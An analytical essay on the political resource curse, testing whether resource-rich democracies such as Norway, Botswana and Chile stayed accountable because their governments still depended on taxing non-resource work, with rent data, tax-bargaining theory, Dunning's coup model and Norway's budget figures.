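# Whether Resource-Rich Democracies Stayed Accountable Because Most Income Was Still Taxed Work

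## The argument and how it can be tested

The political resource curse is the claim that wealth from oil and, on some accounts, minerals works against democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, survey five decades of research and find that scholars have meant several things by the phrase. Some hold that oil makes a government less democratic than it was. Others hold only that dictatorships with oil last longer than those without it, however they came to power. A looser version holds that oil makes regimes of any kind more stable.

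The idea goes back to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. Mahdavy wrote about rentier states, which receive large payments directly from foreign individuals, companies or governments. The term now usually means a state that funds most of its spending from such income rather than from taxes on its residents. Mahdavy observed that such a state could grow without taxing its citizens, which made it independent of them and left it money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Smith and Waldner recount that later writers shortened the point to "no representation without taxation".

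Some resource-rich countries have kept or regained accountable government, meaning that citizens, parliament and courts can find out what rulers do, restrain them and remove them peacefully. The usual examples are Norway with its oil and gas, Botswana with its diamonds, and Chile, a copper producer that returned to elected government in 1990 after a military dictatorship. One common explanation credits institutions. Pouokam (2021), in *Sharing Resource Wealth Inclusively Within and Across Generations*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, takes Botswana and Norway as evidence that strong institutions and citizens' participation in policy make governments answer for resource money. Pouokam uses Chile mainly as a lesson in diversifying an economy.

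Another explanation is that Norway, Botswana and Chile stayed accountable because most of their people still earned their incomes outside the resource sector and their governments still needed taxes. On this view, the three countries don't show how to keep a rent-funded state accountable, because their states were not funded mainly by rents. Their record would then give little reassurance to a society in which nearly all income came from rents, whether from oil or, one day, from AI.

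Both explanations assume that resource wealth tends to damage democracy, which is disputed. Smith and Waldner concede that most published studies find such damage, but they count a substantial minority that find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or a benefit. The United States and Canada industrialized partly on resource revenue and stayed democratic throughout. Terry Lynn Karl, a political scientist whose work they discuss, argued that Venezuela was a fairly stable democracy for decades because of its oil. If oil does not generally damage democracy, Norway's democracy needs no special explanation.

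### The premises

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. A government needs money, and it has to take account of the people whose cooperation brings the money in.
2. When the money comes from taxes on residents, a large part of the population has to cooperate. People must earn taxable income, report it and refrain from hiding it, and they can make all of this harder for a government they distrust.
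3. Residents can therefore accept taxes and gain a say over government in return. This exchange is tax bargaining.
4. A government with large enough rents can do without the exchange, as Mahdavy argued of rentier states, and can use the rents to buy off or suppress the people who would have demanded it.
5. In Norway, Botswana and Chile the rents were large, but the non-resource economy (all production and income outside the resource sector, mostly wages and ordinary business profits) still supplied most people's incomes, and the state still needed revenue from it.
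6. That need kept the bargain alive, and it explains why government in these countries stayed answerable or became so again.
7. Where rents supply almost everything, the need disappears, and the record of these countries gives no reason to expect accountable government to last.

Why taxation might produce accountability is a large, separate question. Even if it does, budgets and employment figures could confirm that all three states needed taxes without showing that this need kept them accountable. Strong courts or a long habit of contested elections might have done so instead.

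Accountable government may also broaden the tax base. A government that answers to its people has reason to educate them and protect their businesses, and the non-resource economy grows as a result. Pouokam reports that Botswana invested an average of 8% of GDP in education between 1998 and 2007, compared with 3% in resource-rich countries generally. If such spending widens the economy, a broad base of taxable work is partly a result of good government, and one cannot simply treat it as the cause.

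The argument is that taxation is necessary for accountable government, not that it is sufficient. Dictatorships that tax heavily are therefore consistent with it. Evidence against it would be a state that hardly needed its residents' taxes but was still accountable to them.

### Tax revenue, taxes on labor, and independent livelihoods

The phrase "the state still needed its people" runs together three claims that call for different evidence.

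One claim is that the state needed tax revenue, from whatever source. This could be true even if the revenue came from customs duties at a single port or a profits tax on a dozen banks and breweries. A government funded that way has to keep importers or bankers content, but it need not bargain with the public.

A narrower claim is that the state needed taxes on labor, such as income tax on wages and payroll contributions. These taxes reach most working households, so any bargain over them has to include most of those households. Sales taxes are harder to classify because workers pay them out of their wages, but shops hand the money to the state. Testing this claim requires knowing which taxes a state collected, so a single total for "non-resource revenue" is not enough.

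The remaining claim, which does not concern taxes, is that most citizens earned a living independently of the state. People whose income does not come from a ministry can join a strike, pay dues to an opposition party or print a newspaper without risking their household's income. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's remark that the last Shah of Iran, who relied on oil, "did not rule through, or in alliance with, any independent social class". Skocpol was partly explaining the revolution of 1979. An independent class can support a ruler as well as restrain him, and the Shah lacked both.

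A country can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. In a country of herders and small farmers who sell cattle and pay no income tax, many people earn an independent living, but the state collects almost no tax on labor. An oil state that employs most of its citizens and taxes their salaries will show labor taxes in its accounts, but it is only recovering some of the oil money it paid them.

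It is also more useful to ask who pays people working outside the resource industry, and with what money, than to count their jobs. The count is not enough because extraction needs few workers, so almost everybody in almost any oil state works outside the industry. Global Geography's *Trinidad and Tobago*, describing the mid-2010s, puts oil and gas at about 40% of GDP but less than 5% of employment.

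### Rent, dependence and abundance

A resource rent is the income from a resource minus the cost of extracting it. That cost includes a normal return on capital, which is roughly the profit investors could have earned elsewhere. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $25 to extract, including $5 of normal profit, the rent is $45. The World Bank's explanation for rents, reproduced by Our World in Data (2026), is that competitors ordinarily expand supply until the excess profit is gone, but nobody can produce more of a resource in fixed supply, so its price can stay far above its cost.

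The World Bank estimates rents by subtracting the average cost of a unit from its price and multiplying the difference by the quantity extracted. FERDI's *Total natural resources rents (% of GDP)* states that the costs include the normal return on capital.

Rent dependence is the share of an economy, or of a state's revenue, that comes from rents. Rent abundance is the amount of rent per person. For the economy as a whole, a simple identity connects them:

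rent per person = (rents ÷ GDP) × (GDP ÷ population)

A country can therefore have high rents per person and depend on them only moderately, if its other income is also high. Trinidad and Tobago had a GDP of $16,637 per person in 2019, according to UNCTAD's *Trinidad and Tobago* (2021), a profile by the United Nations' trade and development body. Rents were 7.91% of GDP that year, or about $1,316 per person, according to IndexMundi's *Trinidad and Tobago*, which republishes World Bank data. Timor-Leste had a GDP of $1,561 per person, according to UNCTAD's *Timor-Leste* (2021), and rents were 45.33% of it, or about $708 per person, according to IndexMundi's *Timor-Leste*. GDP excluding rents was about $15,300 per person in Trinidad and Tobago and about $850 in Timor-Leste. As a result, Trinidad and Tobago had nearly twice as much rent per person, but rent's share of its GDP was less than a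 fifth of the share in Timor-Leste.

Whether abundance or dependence is the better measure depends on how rents are thought to do harm. If they give rulers money for bribes and police, abundance is the better measure, and Trinidad and Tobago was at greater risk than Timor-Leste. Dependence is better if the danger is that rulers can ignore taxpayers, in which case Timor-Leste was at greater risk. The argument about taxed work concerns dependence, specifically how much the state's budget relies on resource rents.

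### How dependent the main cases are

The table gives World Bank estimates of rents as a share of GDP. The figures for Trinidad and Tobago and Timor-Leste come from the pages already named, and four more come from IndexMundi's pages *Norway*, *Botswana*, *Chile* and *Kuwait*. The Saudi figure comes from IndexMundi's *Oil rents (% of GDP)*. The figure for Equatorial Guinea adds oil rents from the same page to gas rents from IndexMundi's *Natural gas rents (% of GDP)*. Guyana's entry is for 2021 because the country began producing oil only at the end of 2019. It combines oil rents from the country ranking *Oil revenue* with mineral rents from PaintMaps' *Mineral rents (% of GDP) (S.America)*.

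| Country | Rents, % of GDP, 2019 | Highest year, 1970–2019 | Missing from the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 7.0 | 12.3 (2008) | Nothing large |
| Botswana | 0.7 | 7.5 (1976) | Diamonds |
| Chile | 2.3 | 17.2 (2006) | Lithium |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 7.9 | 35.2 (1979) | Nothing large |
| Guyana | 31.5 (2021) | – | Forest rents |
| Kuwait | 42.7 | 73.5 (1974) | The year 1979 |
| Timor-Leste | 45.3 | 82.0 (2015) | Oil and gas, 2004–2014 |
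| Saudi Arabia | 24.2 | – | All rents except oil |
| Equatorial Guinea | 29.1 | – | All rents except oil and gas |

On these numbers, the countries with the best reputations have small or moderate rents, as the argument requires. But no single cutoff for rents as a share of GDP separates accountable governments from the rest. Trinidad and Tobago, which has elected its governments since independence in 1962, had a larger share in 1979 than Saudi Arabia had forty years later, although Saudi Arabia's own share in 1979 was surely higher still, given that year's oil prices.

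The table describes economies, whereas the argument turns on treasuries, and the two can look very different. In Kuwait, a general country profile by HistoryCentral puts petroleum at about 90% of government income in the mid-2010s, a period in which rents ranged from roughly a third to a half of GDP. A little arithmetic shows why. Let *r* be rents as a share of GDP, *c* the fraction of those rents that the state collects, and *t* all its other revenue as a share of GDP. Then the share of state revenue that comes from rents is

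*s* = *cr* ÷ (*cr* + *t*)

In a hypothetical country, rents are 40% of GDP and the state collects nine tenths of them, or 36% of GDP. If its other revenue is 4% of GDP, rents supply 90% of the budget. If it raises 24% of GDP by taxing the rest of the economy, rents supply 60%. In a second hypothetical country, rents are 10% of GDP and the state collects most of them, or 8% of GDP. Rents supply 20% of its budget if other revenue is 32% of GDP, but 80% if other revenue is 2%.

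So the size of the rents does not determine how much a state needs its taxpayers. Governments choose *t*, within limits, and two governments with the same oil rents can choose very different values. This complicates the argument above, in which the need for taxes comes before accountability. A state may collect taxes that it could have done without for a time because voters or parliament wanted it to save the oil money, and in that case accountability came first.

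The fraction *c* also varies. In the oil and coal states of the United States, private companies own the industry, and the rents do not go directly to the government. Researchers have not always distinguished an economy's dependence on resources from a government's dependence on resource revenue. Michael Ross's 2001 study, which established the political resource curse as a field of statistical research, measured fuel exports as a share of GDP. Smith and Waldner point out that this shifted attention from the rentier state to the rentier economy. Results based on this measure are only indirect evidence of whether governments needed taxes.

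Sources also disagree about dependence for more ordinary reasons. The World Bank's mineral series covers ten minerals but not diamonds, so its figure of 0.7% for Botswana is close to useless here. The US Geological Survey puts mining at 10.5% of Botswana's GDP in 2024 and diamonds at about 70% of exports, but the GDP share measures output rather than rent. Estimates of rent also depend on what return the statistician regards as normal. The *Botswana Mineral Accounts Report*, from the country's geoscience institute (BGI), has a section on how this assumption affects the result and another comparing rents with mining revenue.

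Chile's apparent dependence on resources varies greatly with the year chosen. CEIC's *Chile Environmental*, which uses a newer edition of the World Bank series, puts rents at 5.5% of GDP in 2020 and 16.9% in 2021. IISD's *Country Profile Chile* (2026) gives 16% for minerals alone in 2021, which suggests heavy dependence, while the 2.3% in the table suggests very little. The World Bank has also revised the series. Chile's lowest year on record was 2019 in the older edition but is 1998 in the newer one, at 2.5%, so the estimate for 2019 must have gone up.

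War can distort a single year's figures even more. In 1991, after Iraq's invasion and the burning of the oil wells, rents fell to 9% of Kuwait's GDP. That was less than Norway's share in 2008, even though Kuwait had not become a country like Norway.

Two reputable sources give very different figures for Timor-Leste in 2015. The World Bank estimates its resource rents at 82% of GDP. The EITI, an international initiative under which governments and companies disclose their resource payments, reports that petroleum contributed $1 billion, equal to 48% of GDP and 85% of state revenue. The EITI figure appears to count what reached the government. The World Bank subtracts only costs from the value of everything extracted, which the EITI put at $2.1 billion, so its figure includes the companies' share of the rent. The 85% is the right figure for an argument about what rulers could spend without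 taxing anyone.

### What would count as a precedent

The sharpest test of the argument is to look for a state where its last premise should hold and see what happened there. A near-total rent state here means one that draws at least three quarters of its revenue from rents or similar outside income. Royalties, grants and fees from foreigners all count because they are windfalls, meaning public money that a government receives without raising it from residents. A state would be a precedent for accountable government without taxed work if it was a near-total rent state for at least ten years, incumbents lost elections and left office, and parliament or the courts checked spending.

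The threshold of three quarters is a judgment, and a fairly lenient one for anyone seeking a precedent. A government that raises a quarter of its budget from residents would still be hurt by a tax strike, so a case at 95% would be stronger evidence than a case at 76%.

The test uses a ten-year period because resource revenue is volatile. Pouokam notes that government revenues in resource-rich countries have followed world commodity prices almost exactly over two decades. A state can cross the threshold in a boom and fall back before its politics has had time to change. Timor-Leste's petroleum revenue fell from $3.8 billion in 2012 to $1 billion in 2015, according to the EITI. Petroleum's share of government revenue, 85% in 2015, was down to 64% by 2020, according to the USGS, which would put the country below the threshold. Whether it fell below depends on how we count withdrawals from a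 fund built from earlier oil revenue. This test counts them as rents, since no resident paid them in tax.

Elections alone would not satisfy the test. In a state funded by resource rent, parties may compete hard for the right to hand out the money and still agree that nobody should look closely at the accounts. The test therefore also requires that a parliament or court acted on spending, for example by rejecting a budget, stopping a payment or forcing a minister to disclose one. A parliament that questions ministers and blocks laws under a ruling family that no election can remove also falls short. It has achieved part of accountability, however, and such a case can help show which parts survive when the state depends on rent.

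One clear precedent would show that accountable government without much taxed work is possible, though not that it is likely. Finding none would be only limited evidence against it, because few states have ever drawn three quarters of their revenue from outside, and some of the best known are monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula whose families ruled before the oil money arrived. Smith and Waldner argue that the political resource curse, so far as it exists, is overwhelmingly confined to that group, and that the evidence for it disappears once they correct for survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted. A monarchy that remained a monarchy after finding oil is weak evidence about how oil affects an elected government. Better evidence comes from countries that already held competitive elections when the money arrived, or that acquired elections and oil revenue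 at about the same time.

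## Why taxing people might make a government answer to them

Tax bargaining theory begins with the fact that taxpayers have money a ruler wants and can make it hard to collect. They can report less than they earn, deal in cash, move their business abroad or openly refuse to pay. How much this hurts a government depends on how much of its money comes from them. If taxpayers withhold a tenth of what they owe, a state that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes loses 8% of its revenue and could be unable to pay many soldiers and teachers, while a state that gets 5% from taxes loses only 0.5%. If the second state's other 95% came from oil and moved with the oil price, a 1% drop in the price would cost it nearly twice as much as the withheld taxes.

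A ruler can collect taxes by force instead of making concessions to taxpayers. In *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries*, the political scientist Moore (2004) explains why historians think force often worked badly in Europe. Forced collection provoked resistance, and the collectors could keep much of the money. Taxes that people had agreed to were cheaper to collect and easier to predict, and people who already shared in decisions were more willing to pay in an emergency such as a war. Both sides could therefore gain from an agreement, although the ruler had to give up some power immediately and wait years for the benefit.

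Governments still commonly use force to collect taxes. Moore's *How Does Taxation Affect the Quality of Governance?* (2007) describes local officials in rural China who demanded a long list of levies from householders and beat those who could not pay. In a milder example, revenue officers return to a brewery that has already paid its taxes for the quarter, ask for more, and hint that they could always find some regulation the company has broken. In both examples, officials badly want tax money but give taxpayers no say in return. A government that needs taxes has a reason to bargain with taxpayers, but it will do so only if coercing them one at a time is harder.

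Taxation may also make people watch what the government spends. Someone who has paid tax on their wages has a grievance when a minister wastes the money, and may feel entitled to complain where someone living on oil money does not. Moore admits that nobody knows how strong this sense of entitlement is, though one account of Indonesia reported it after the government broadened the tax base in 1984.

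The strongest reaction to a tax can come from shopkeepers rather than wage earners. Many developing countries now rely on value-added tax, a sales tax that each business in the chain of production pays on the value it adds. Shoppers may hardly notice it, but shopkeepers have to keep books for it, and Moore argues that politically it acts as a direct tax on them. Its introduction in Ghana in 1995 set off riots in which several people died. If the protest comes from shopkeepers, tax bargaining can happen even where few people pay income tax, but the government bargains with traders instead of the whole workforce.

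Collecting broad taxes also forces a state to build offices, employ trained officials who pass the money on to the treasury, and keep registers of who owns and earns what. Collecting money from an oil field takes only a few specialists, whom a ruler can hire abroad. The difference matters for accountability because a parliament must be able to trace spending before it can question it. Moore points to Indonesia under President Suharto, where the state oil company Pertamina raised and spent money largely outside the official budget.

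Good records can also serve an unaccountable ruler. *Building Leviathan* (2002) describes how imperial China chose magistrates by competitive examination and used them to collect land tax every year from 90 million acres. China had one of the most capable tax administrations in the world but no elected parliament. Records make it possible to hold a government to account only if someone outside the government can see and act on them.

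### From European parliaments to rentier states

Most of the evidence for tax bargaining comes from early modern Europe, especially England. Seventeenth-century rulers spent most of their money on war. The Stuart kings and Parliament fought over who had the right to authorize taxes. Parliament won, and from then on a king who wanted an army had to ask it for the money. Moore cites figures showing that Parliament authorized about a quarter of the crown's revenue between 1560 and 1640 but 97% between 1689 and 1714.

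In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, Bates and Lien (1985) turned this history into an economic model. They argue that a government that needs revenue may adopt the policies taxpayers prefer to make them more willing to pay. Taxpayers can get a better bargain the more easily they can move what they own. A London merchant could take his trade to Amsterdam if the king treated him badly, so the king had reason to please him. A peasant could not move his field, and rulers generally relied on landlords or hired collectors to extract taxes from him.

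This result counts against the claim that taxed work in itself protects democracy. Bates and Lien recognize that their model explains how particular groups gain control over policy, and so also shows the limits of democracy. Most wage earners are less mobile than merchants. They have little chance to withhold tax that an employer deducts before paying them, although they can strike or work off the books. A state may therefore depend heavily on taxing wages even if wage earners have little power to refuse.

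Rentier-state theory applies the same reasoning in reverse. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed Mahdavy's account of such states in the 1980s, mainly for the Arab oil producers. Luciani contrasted states that live by taxing domestic production with states whose main economic role is to distribute money from abroad. Beblawi added that only a few people in a rentier economy help to produce the rent, while most distribute or spend it. His point is therefore about independent livelihoods as well as taxes.

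Moore widened the theory from oil to other revenue that takes little effort to collect, including foreign aid, military subsidies and payments for bases. He calls all of it unearned income. He also adds to the dangers Mahdavy saw, arguing that a state with enough of this income becomes a more tempting target for a coup, which makes those in power reluctant to share it.

The European record offers little direct evidence for this half of the theory. Apart from sixteenth-century Spain, with its American treasure, and contemporary Russia, Moore finds almost no rentier states in European history. Nearly all European rulers needed taxes, and they dealt with their subjects in very different ways.

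Moore also doubts that the European bargain would work the same way today. A seventeenth-century taxpayer could judge the government mainly by its wars. A modern citizen may pay income tax, draw a state pension and have a daughter who teaches in a public school, so it is hard to predict whether they will campaign for lower taxes or higher spending. Large companies often negotiate their own exemptions instead of bargaining alongside other taxpayers. Governments can also borrow abroad, whereas many who lent to the eighteenth-century British state also paid its taxes and sat in Parliament.

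A more recent case suggests that the bargain can still happen, and within years instead of centuries. Moore draws on Gerald Easter's comparison of Poland and Russia after communism. The Russian government relied on a few very large enterprises for revenue, tried to bargain with the people who controlled them, and later turned to coercion, including raids by tax police. Poland had no such enterprises to rely on, so it taxed employees and small firms. That met more resistance at first, but it produced steadier revenue and contributed to a settlement between the government and organized labor. Poland and Russia differed in many other ways, including their earlier experience of independent trade unions, so taxation cannot fully explain the different outcomes.

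### Do people react to taxes or to what they get for them?

In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, Ross (2004) separately tested two versions of the claim that taxation leads to representation. The first is that people demand a say when the government takes more of their money, regardless of how it is spent. The second is that people demand a say when their taxes rise relative to the services they receive.

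One version of the argument is that people demand representation when taxes rise, and another is that they demand it when taxes rise relative to the services they receive. A household might pay $2,000 in taxes and receive services worth $2,000. If the government raises both to $3,000, the first version predicts more pressure for representation and the second predicts no change. If the government instead keeps the tax at $2,000 and cuts services to $1,000, only the second version predicts more pressure. Ross used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found support for the second version but not the first.

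High taxes in Norway or any other resource-rich democracy are not enough to show that its citizens remained as demanding as taxpayers elsewhere. Suppose an oil state taxes each household $2,000, adds $1,000 of oil money and provides services worth $3,000. A neighboring state without oil also taxes each household $2,000 but can provide only $2,000 of services. If people react only to how much they are taxed, both governments face the same pressure. If they compare taxes with services, the oil state's government faces less pressure even though it taxes just as heavily.

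The services version also implies that an oil state may face demands for representation without raising any taxes. A fall in the oil price could force it to cut subsidies or public salaries, and its citizens would then get a worse deal.

### Objections from history

Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that the English Parliament grew because the crown was unusually strong. This contradicts the usual account, in which a king weakened by war had to grant rights in exchange for money. The king imposed representation as a duty before anyone demanded it as a right. Nobles held their land from him and had to attend when he summoned them. He also ordered counties and towns to send representatives with full power to bind their communities, so that nobody at home could later reject what the representatives had agreed. Communities had to pay for this, and a knight's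 attendance could cost them double his daily wage for military service.

Boucoyannis sees a strong state even in the apparent counterexample of Magna Carta, the charter that rebel barons forced on King John in 1215. John had by then taken extraordinary sums from the barons for nearly two decades, which Boucoyannis argues a weak state could not have done. Only two of the charter's 63 articles dealt with taxation, and later reissues left both out. By 1400 Parliament had asked kings to reconfirm the charter forty times, usually when they wanted money. Kings repeatedly made and broke these promises, but Parliament kept granting the taxes.

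Comparison with the rest of Europe strengthens the argument. Towns in León, Catalonia and Portugal sent representatives to assemblies before English towns did so regularly, and in 1295 the assembly of Castile-León had members from 130 towns. But rulers there were too weak to tax the nobles, the only group strong enough to resist the crown over the long run. Because the nobles paid no taxes, they had little reason to defend the assemblies, which declined. English nobles did pay, so they had a reason to organize around Parliament, where taxes were set.

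Boucoyannis does not deny that once a parliament existed, taxpayers could bargain through it for further rights, as they did in the seventeenth century. The objection therefore applies less to Norway, where the question is whether an existing parliament kept its power after oil arrived. How medieval kings summoned knights is weak evidence about that. But the objection does imply that accountability depends on taxing the people strong enough to resist a government, who may be landowners or company directors rather than ordinary workers. It also suggests that cutting off a weak state's oil or aid would probably not be enough to produce democracy, because a government that cannot tax its elite cannot bargain with them over taxes.

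Michael Herb, a political scientist who studies the Gulf monarchies, objects that modern parliaments lack the power that made early assemblies useful to kings. Early assemblies helped collect taxes. A king with few officials relied on local notables to assess their neighbors and bring in the money, so an assembly that refused to help could leave him with nothing. A modern parliament passes a tax law, and a government agency and thousands of employers collect the money. If a ruler closes the parliament, the agency can go on collecting.

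Herb's objection weakens the link between needing taxes and needing a parliament. A modern dictator who depends on income tax has to worry about evasion, strikes and capital leaving the country, but he can try to prevent these by keeping business owners content or hiring more inspectors. An elected parliament helps him only if people pay taxes more willingly because they are represented. Moore thinks they do, and regards the legislature as a convenient place to bargain over taxes, but it is much less clear that a legislature is necessary for this.

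### Dunning's model: rents can also protect democracy

In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Thad Dunning agrees with rentier theorists that rents replace taxes but disagrees about the consequences. In his model, lower taxes can help democracy survive because they give the rich less reason to overthrow it.

The basic model has a poor majority and a rich elite. The majority governs and decides how to distribute the resource rents and how heavily to tax income from the rest of the economy. The tax stands for any policy that redistributes private wealth, including land reform. The elite then decides whether to support a coup. A coup gives the elite control of the rents and lets it reset the tax rate; otherwise, the majority's policy takes effect. A coup also has downsides for the elite, such as the risk of prison or exile if it fails. The elite supports a coup when it expects the gains to outweigh these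 downsides.

Resource rents have opposing effects on an elite's decision whether to overthrow democracy. They increase what the elite would gain by seizing the state, but they also give the majority money to spend without taxing the rich, which makes democracy less threatening to the elite.

The elite's decision to attempt a coup also depends on what it expects later. It may be able to organize a coup this year but not next year. The majority can offer it a share of the rents today but cannot bind itself to keep paying once the threat has passed, which gives the elite a reason to act while it can. But if rents are likely to keep taxes low for years, the elite has less reason to fear a future majority that faces no threat of a coup.

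An invented example, simpler than Dunning's model, shows when each effect is larger. A country's non-resource income is 100, and the rich earn 80 of it. The majority wants public spending equal to 30% of non-resource income, and it spends the resource rents first, then raises the rest with a flat tax. A coup would free the rich from this tax and let them keep 40% of the rents, while the other 60% would go to soldiers and allies.

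Without rents, the government raises 30 in taxes and the rich pay 24 of it, so a coup would be worth 24 to them. With rents of 20, the government needs only 10 in taxes and the rich pay 8. A coup would also let them seize 8 of the rents, so it would be worth 16 to them. If a coup costs 20, the rich would support one in the country without rents but not in the one with rents.

The table compares this country with one where the rich earn only 30% of non-resource income, and with one where non-resource income is 10 instead of 100. Everything else stays the same.

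| Non-resource economy | Value of a coup to the rich, no rents | Tax avoided, rents of 20 | Rents seized, rents of 20 | Value of a coup, rents of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and unequal | 24 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Large and more equal | 9 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Small and unequal | 2.4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Rents make a coup less attractive only in the large, unequal economy. In the more equal one, the rich were paying only 30% of the taxes, so they save less from lower taxes than they could gain by seizing 40% of the rents. In the small economy, the rich would have paid only 2.4 in tax without rents, so rents can save them at most 2.4, while the amount they could seize grows with every additional unit of rent.

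The protection also disappears in the large, unequal country if rents keep growing. Rents of 30 cover all the spending the majority wanted, so there are no taxes left to cut, and a coup is worth only 12. Rents above 30 just make a coup more valuable. At rents of 50 it is worth 20, which equals its cost, and at 60 it is worth 24, as much as in the country without rents.

According to the *Journal of Political Inquiry*'s *"Crude Democracy" Book Review*, Dunning expected to find the democratic effect most readily in Latin America, where incomes outside the resource sector were very unequal and dependence on resources was fairly low. Venezuela is his main example. Its democracy survived the 1960s and 1970s, when coups brought down elected governments across South America, and became less stable after oil revenue fell in the 1980s. The timing fits the model, but it would also fit the simpler explanation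 that any government becomes unpopular when it runs short of money. Dunning also applies the model to Chile and Botswana.

The model explains why an elite might tolerate elections, which are only part of accountability. It also assumes that the rich want to protect money they made outside the state. In a country where the largest fortunes come from government contracts, the rich themselves depend on the rents, so the promise of lower taxes on private business matters much less to them.

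Tax bargaining theory and Dunning's model both expect democracy to be safer when the non-resource economy is large. In tax bargaining theory this is because the government has to tax that economy, while in Dunning's model it is because the government could tax it heavily but resource rents allow it not to. Since both predict the same pattern, finding a large non-resource economy in a democratic resource state cannot show which is right. Tax policy after the resource money arrived is better evidence. If the government cut taxes on the rich and the rich then stopped supporting coups, that would favor Dunning. If it kept taxing widely, and taxpayers used their leverage to make the government disclose its budget or limit spending, that would favor tax bargaining.

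## Norway taxed its people before and during the oil age

Since 1884, a Norwegian cabinet has needed the support of the Storting, the national parliament, to stay in office. All men could vote from 1898 and all women from 1913. When drillers found a large oil field in the Norwegian North Sea in 1969, the country had been a full democracy for more than half a century. Gylfason (2010), in *Oil Management*, regards this early start to democracy as the clearest difference between Norway and oil exporters such as Iran, Libya and Nigeria.

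Norwegian tax offices also reached most households by then. Employers began deducting income tax from wages in the 1950s. A national insurance scheme, funded partly by payroll contributions, started in 1967, and value-added tax replaced a sales tax in 1970. Total taxes came to roughly a third of GDP. Income taxes and taxes on goods each made up about two fifths of that, and social security contributions made up most of the rest. Taxpayers worked in farming, fishing, shipping and factories, many of which ran on hydropower.

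Oil took time to make the state rich. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) describes how the country ran large deficits with the rest of the world in the 1970s while it built up the industry, and became a net international creditor only in 1995. In the first years of production, the government could not have replaced its taxes with oil money.

Norway's taxable workforce also grew. The share of adults in the labor force rose from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006, mainly because far more women took paid jobs. The state encouraged this by subsidizing higher education and day care, and many of the new jobs were in public services that oil revenue helped to expand. Some of Norway's oil money therefore helped increase the number of taxpayers.

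### Petroleum income since the 1970s

According to Gylfason, petroleum grew from nothing in 1970 to about a quarter of GDP around 2010, when it supplied a third of government budget revenue. Its share moved with prices, which collapsed in 1986 and again in 1998. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices, oil and shipping together made up 35% of GDP, according to Blöchliger and Jin in the OECD's 2026 survey of the Norwegian economy. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate, the state agency that oversees the industry, expects petroleum to make up 22% of GDP and 47% of exports in 2026. These GDP shares are well above the World Bank's estimates of rent because they include the industry's wages and capital costs.

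The state has collected about 80% of the rent over the years, by Gylfason's estimate. Oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22% and then a special tax of 71.8% on what remains. A profit of 100 therefore yields 22 in company tax and about 56 in special tax, for a total of 78. The state also owns shares in many oil and gas fields and holds 67% of Equinor, formerly the state oil company Statoil. Norskpetroleum.no's *The government's revenues* breaks down an estimated NOK 656 billion for 2025 into about NOK 382 billion from taxes and fees, NOK 239 billion from the fields the state partly owns, and NOK 35 billion from Equinor dividends.

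Very little of this goes straight into public services. The government puts its petroleum income into a sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests it abroad. A fiscal rule limits withdrawals over time to the fund's expected real return, now estimated at 3% a year, so a good year for oil adds only a little to each later budget. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *The National Budget 2026* (2025) estimates that the NOK 664 billion the state then expected for 2025 will support close to NOK 20 billion of spending a year from then on.

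The 2026 budget shows how far the fund separates spending from petroleum income. In October 2025 the government expected NOK 521 billion of petroleum income in 2026. By May 2026 war in the Middle East had pushed up prices, and the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) raised the forecast by almost a third, to NOK 686 billion. The amount the government planned to take from the fund stayed at about NOK 579 billion. If Norway spent its oil money as it arrived, ministers would have had another NOK 165 billion to spend.

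### How much of the budget taxes pay for

The table's figures come from *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*, a chapter of the budget the Norwegian government proposed in October 2025. The "mainland" economy is everything except petroleum and ocean shipping, so it roughly matches the non-resource economy. Spending excludes what the state invests in oil and gas.

| Central government, NOK billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
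|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes from the mainland | 1,398 | 1,421 | 1,560 |
| Other non-petroleum income | 175 | 164 | 152 |
| Net petroleum income | 702 | 664 | 521 |
| Spending | 1,905 | 2,073 | 2,165 |
| Mainland taxes, % of spending | 73 | 69 | 72 |
| Fund money, % of spending | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.8 |

The percentages for fund money are adjusted for the business cycle and one-off items, so they do not fit exactly with the rows above them. The adjustment matters most in 2026, when a change in the timing of tax payments moved extra revenue into the year. Without the NOK 94 billion of accounting effects that the ministry removes, mainland taxes would pay for about 68% of spending instead of 72%.

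Taxes still cover more than two thirds of the budget, and much of the burden falls on labor. Blöchliger and Jin find that Norway taxes work and capital fairly heavily but consumption and owner-occupied housing lightly. Statistics Norway's *high and declining surplus* reports that taxes outside the petroleum sector averaged 44.3% of mainland GDP from 2000 to 2009 and 42% in the next decade, and were just over 40% in 2025. That is still well above the third or so of GDP that Norwegians paid in the late 1960s, before oil.

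These totals slightly overstate the state's independence from rent. Some mainland taxes fall on other natural resources, including hydropower and fish farming. The state also employs many taxpayers, and some of their wages come from the fund. As a rough estimate, if all NOK 534 billion of cycle-adjusted fund spending in 2025 became income in Norway and was taxed at the mainland average of 40%, about NOK 214 billion would return as tax, equal to 15% of the mainland taxes in the table. The real figure could be lower, because Norway spends part of the money abroad, notably on military aid to Ukraine, or higher, because recipients spend the money again. Either way, most of the tax revenue comes from income that the fund did not pay for.

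The state's current petroleum income could not have replaced these taxes. In 2025, its net petroleum income and the fund's NOK 428 billion in interest and dividends would together have covered only about 53% of government spending. But according to Blöchliger and Jin, the fund was worth NOK 21,500 billion at the end of that year, or about $370,000 per resident. That is 15 times what the central government collected in mainland taxes in 2025, so it could have abolished those taxes for 15 years by running the fund down, even if the fund earned nothing in the meantime.

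Norway therefore still needs taxes partly because its accountable parliament, the Storting, decided to save the oil money and has kept to that decision through several changes of government. The choice was easier in the early decades, when the country had no such savings and could not have lived on oil for long.

### The argument over growing reliance on the fund

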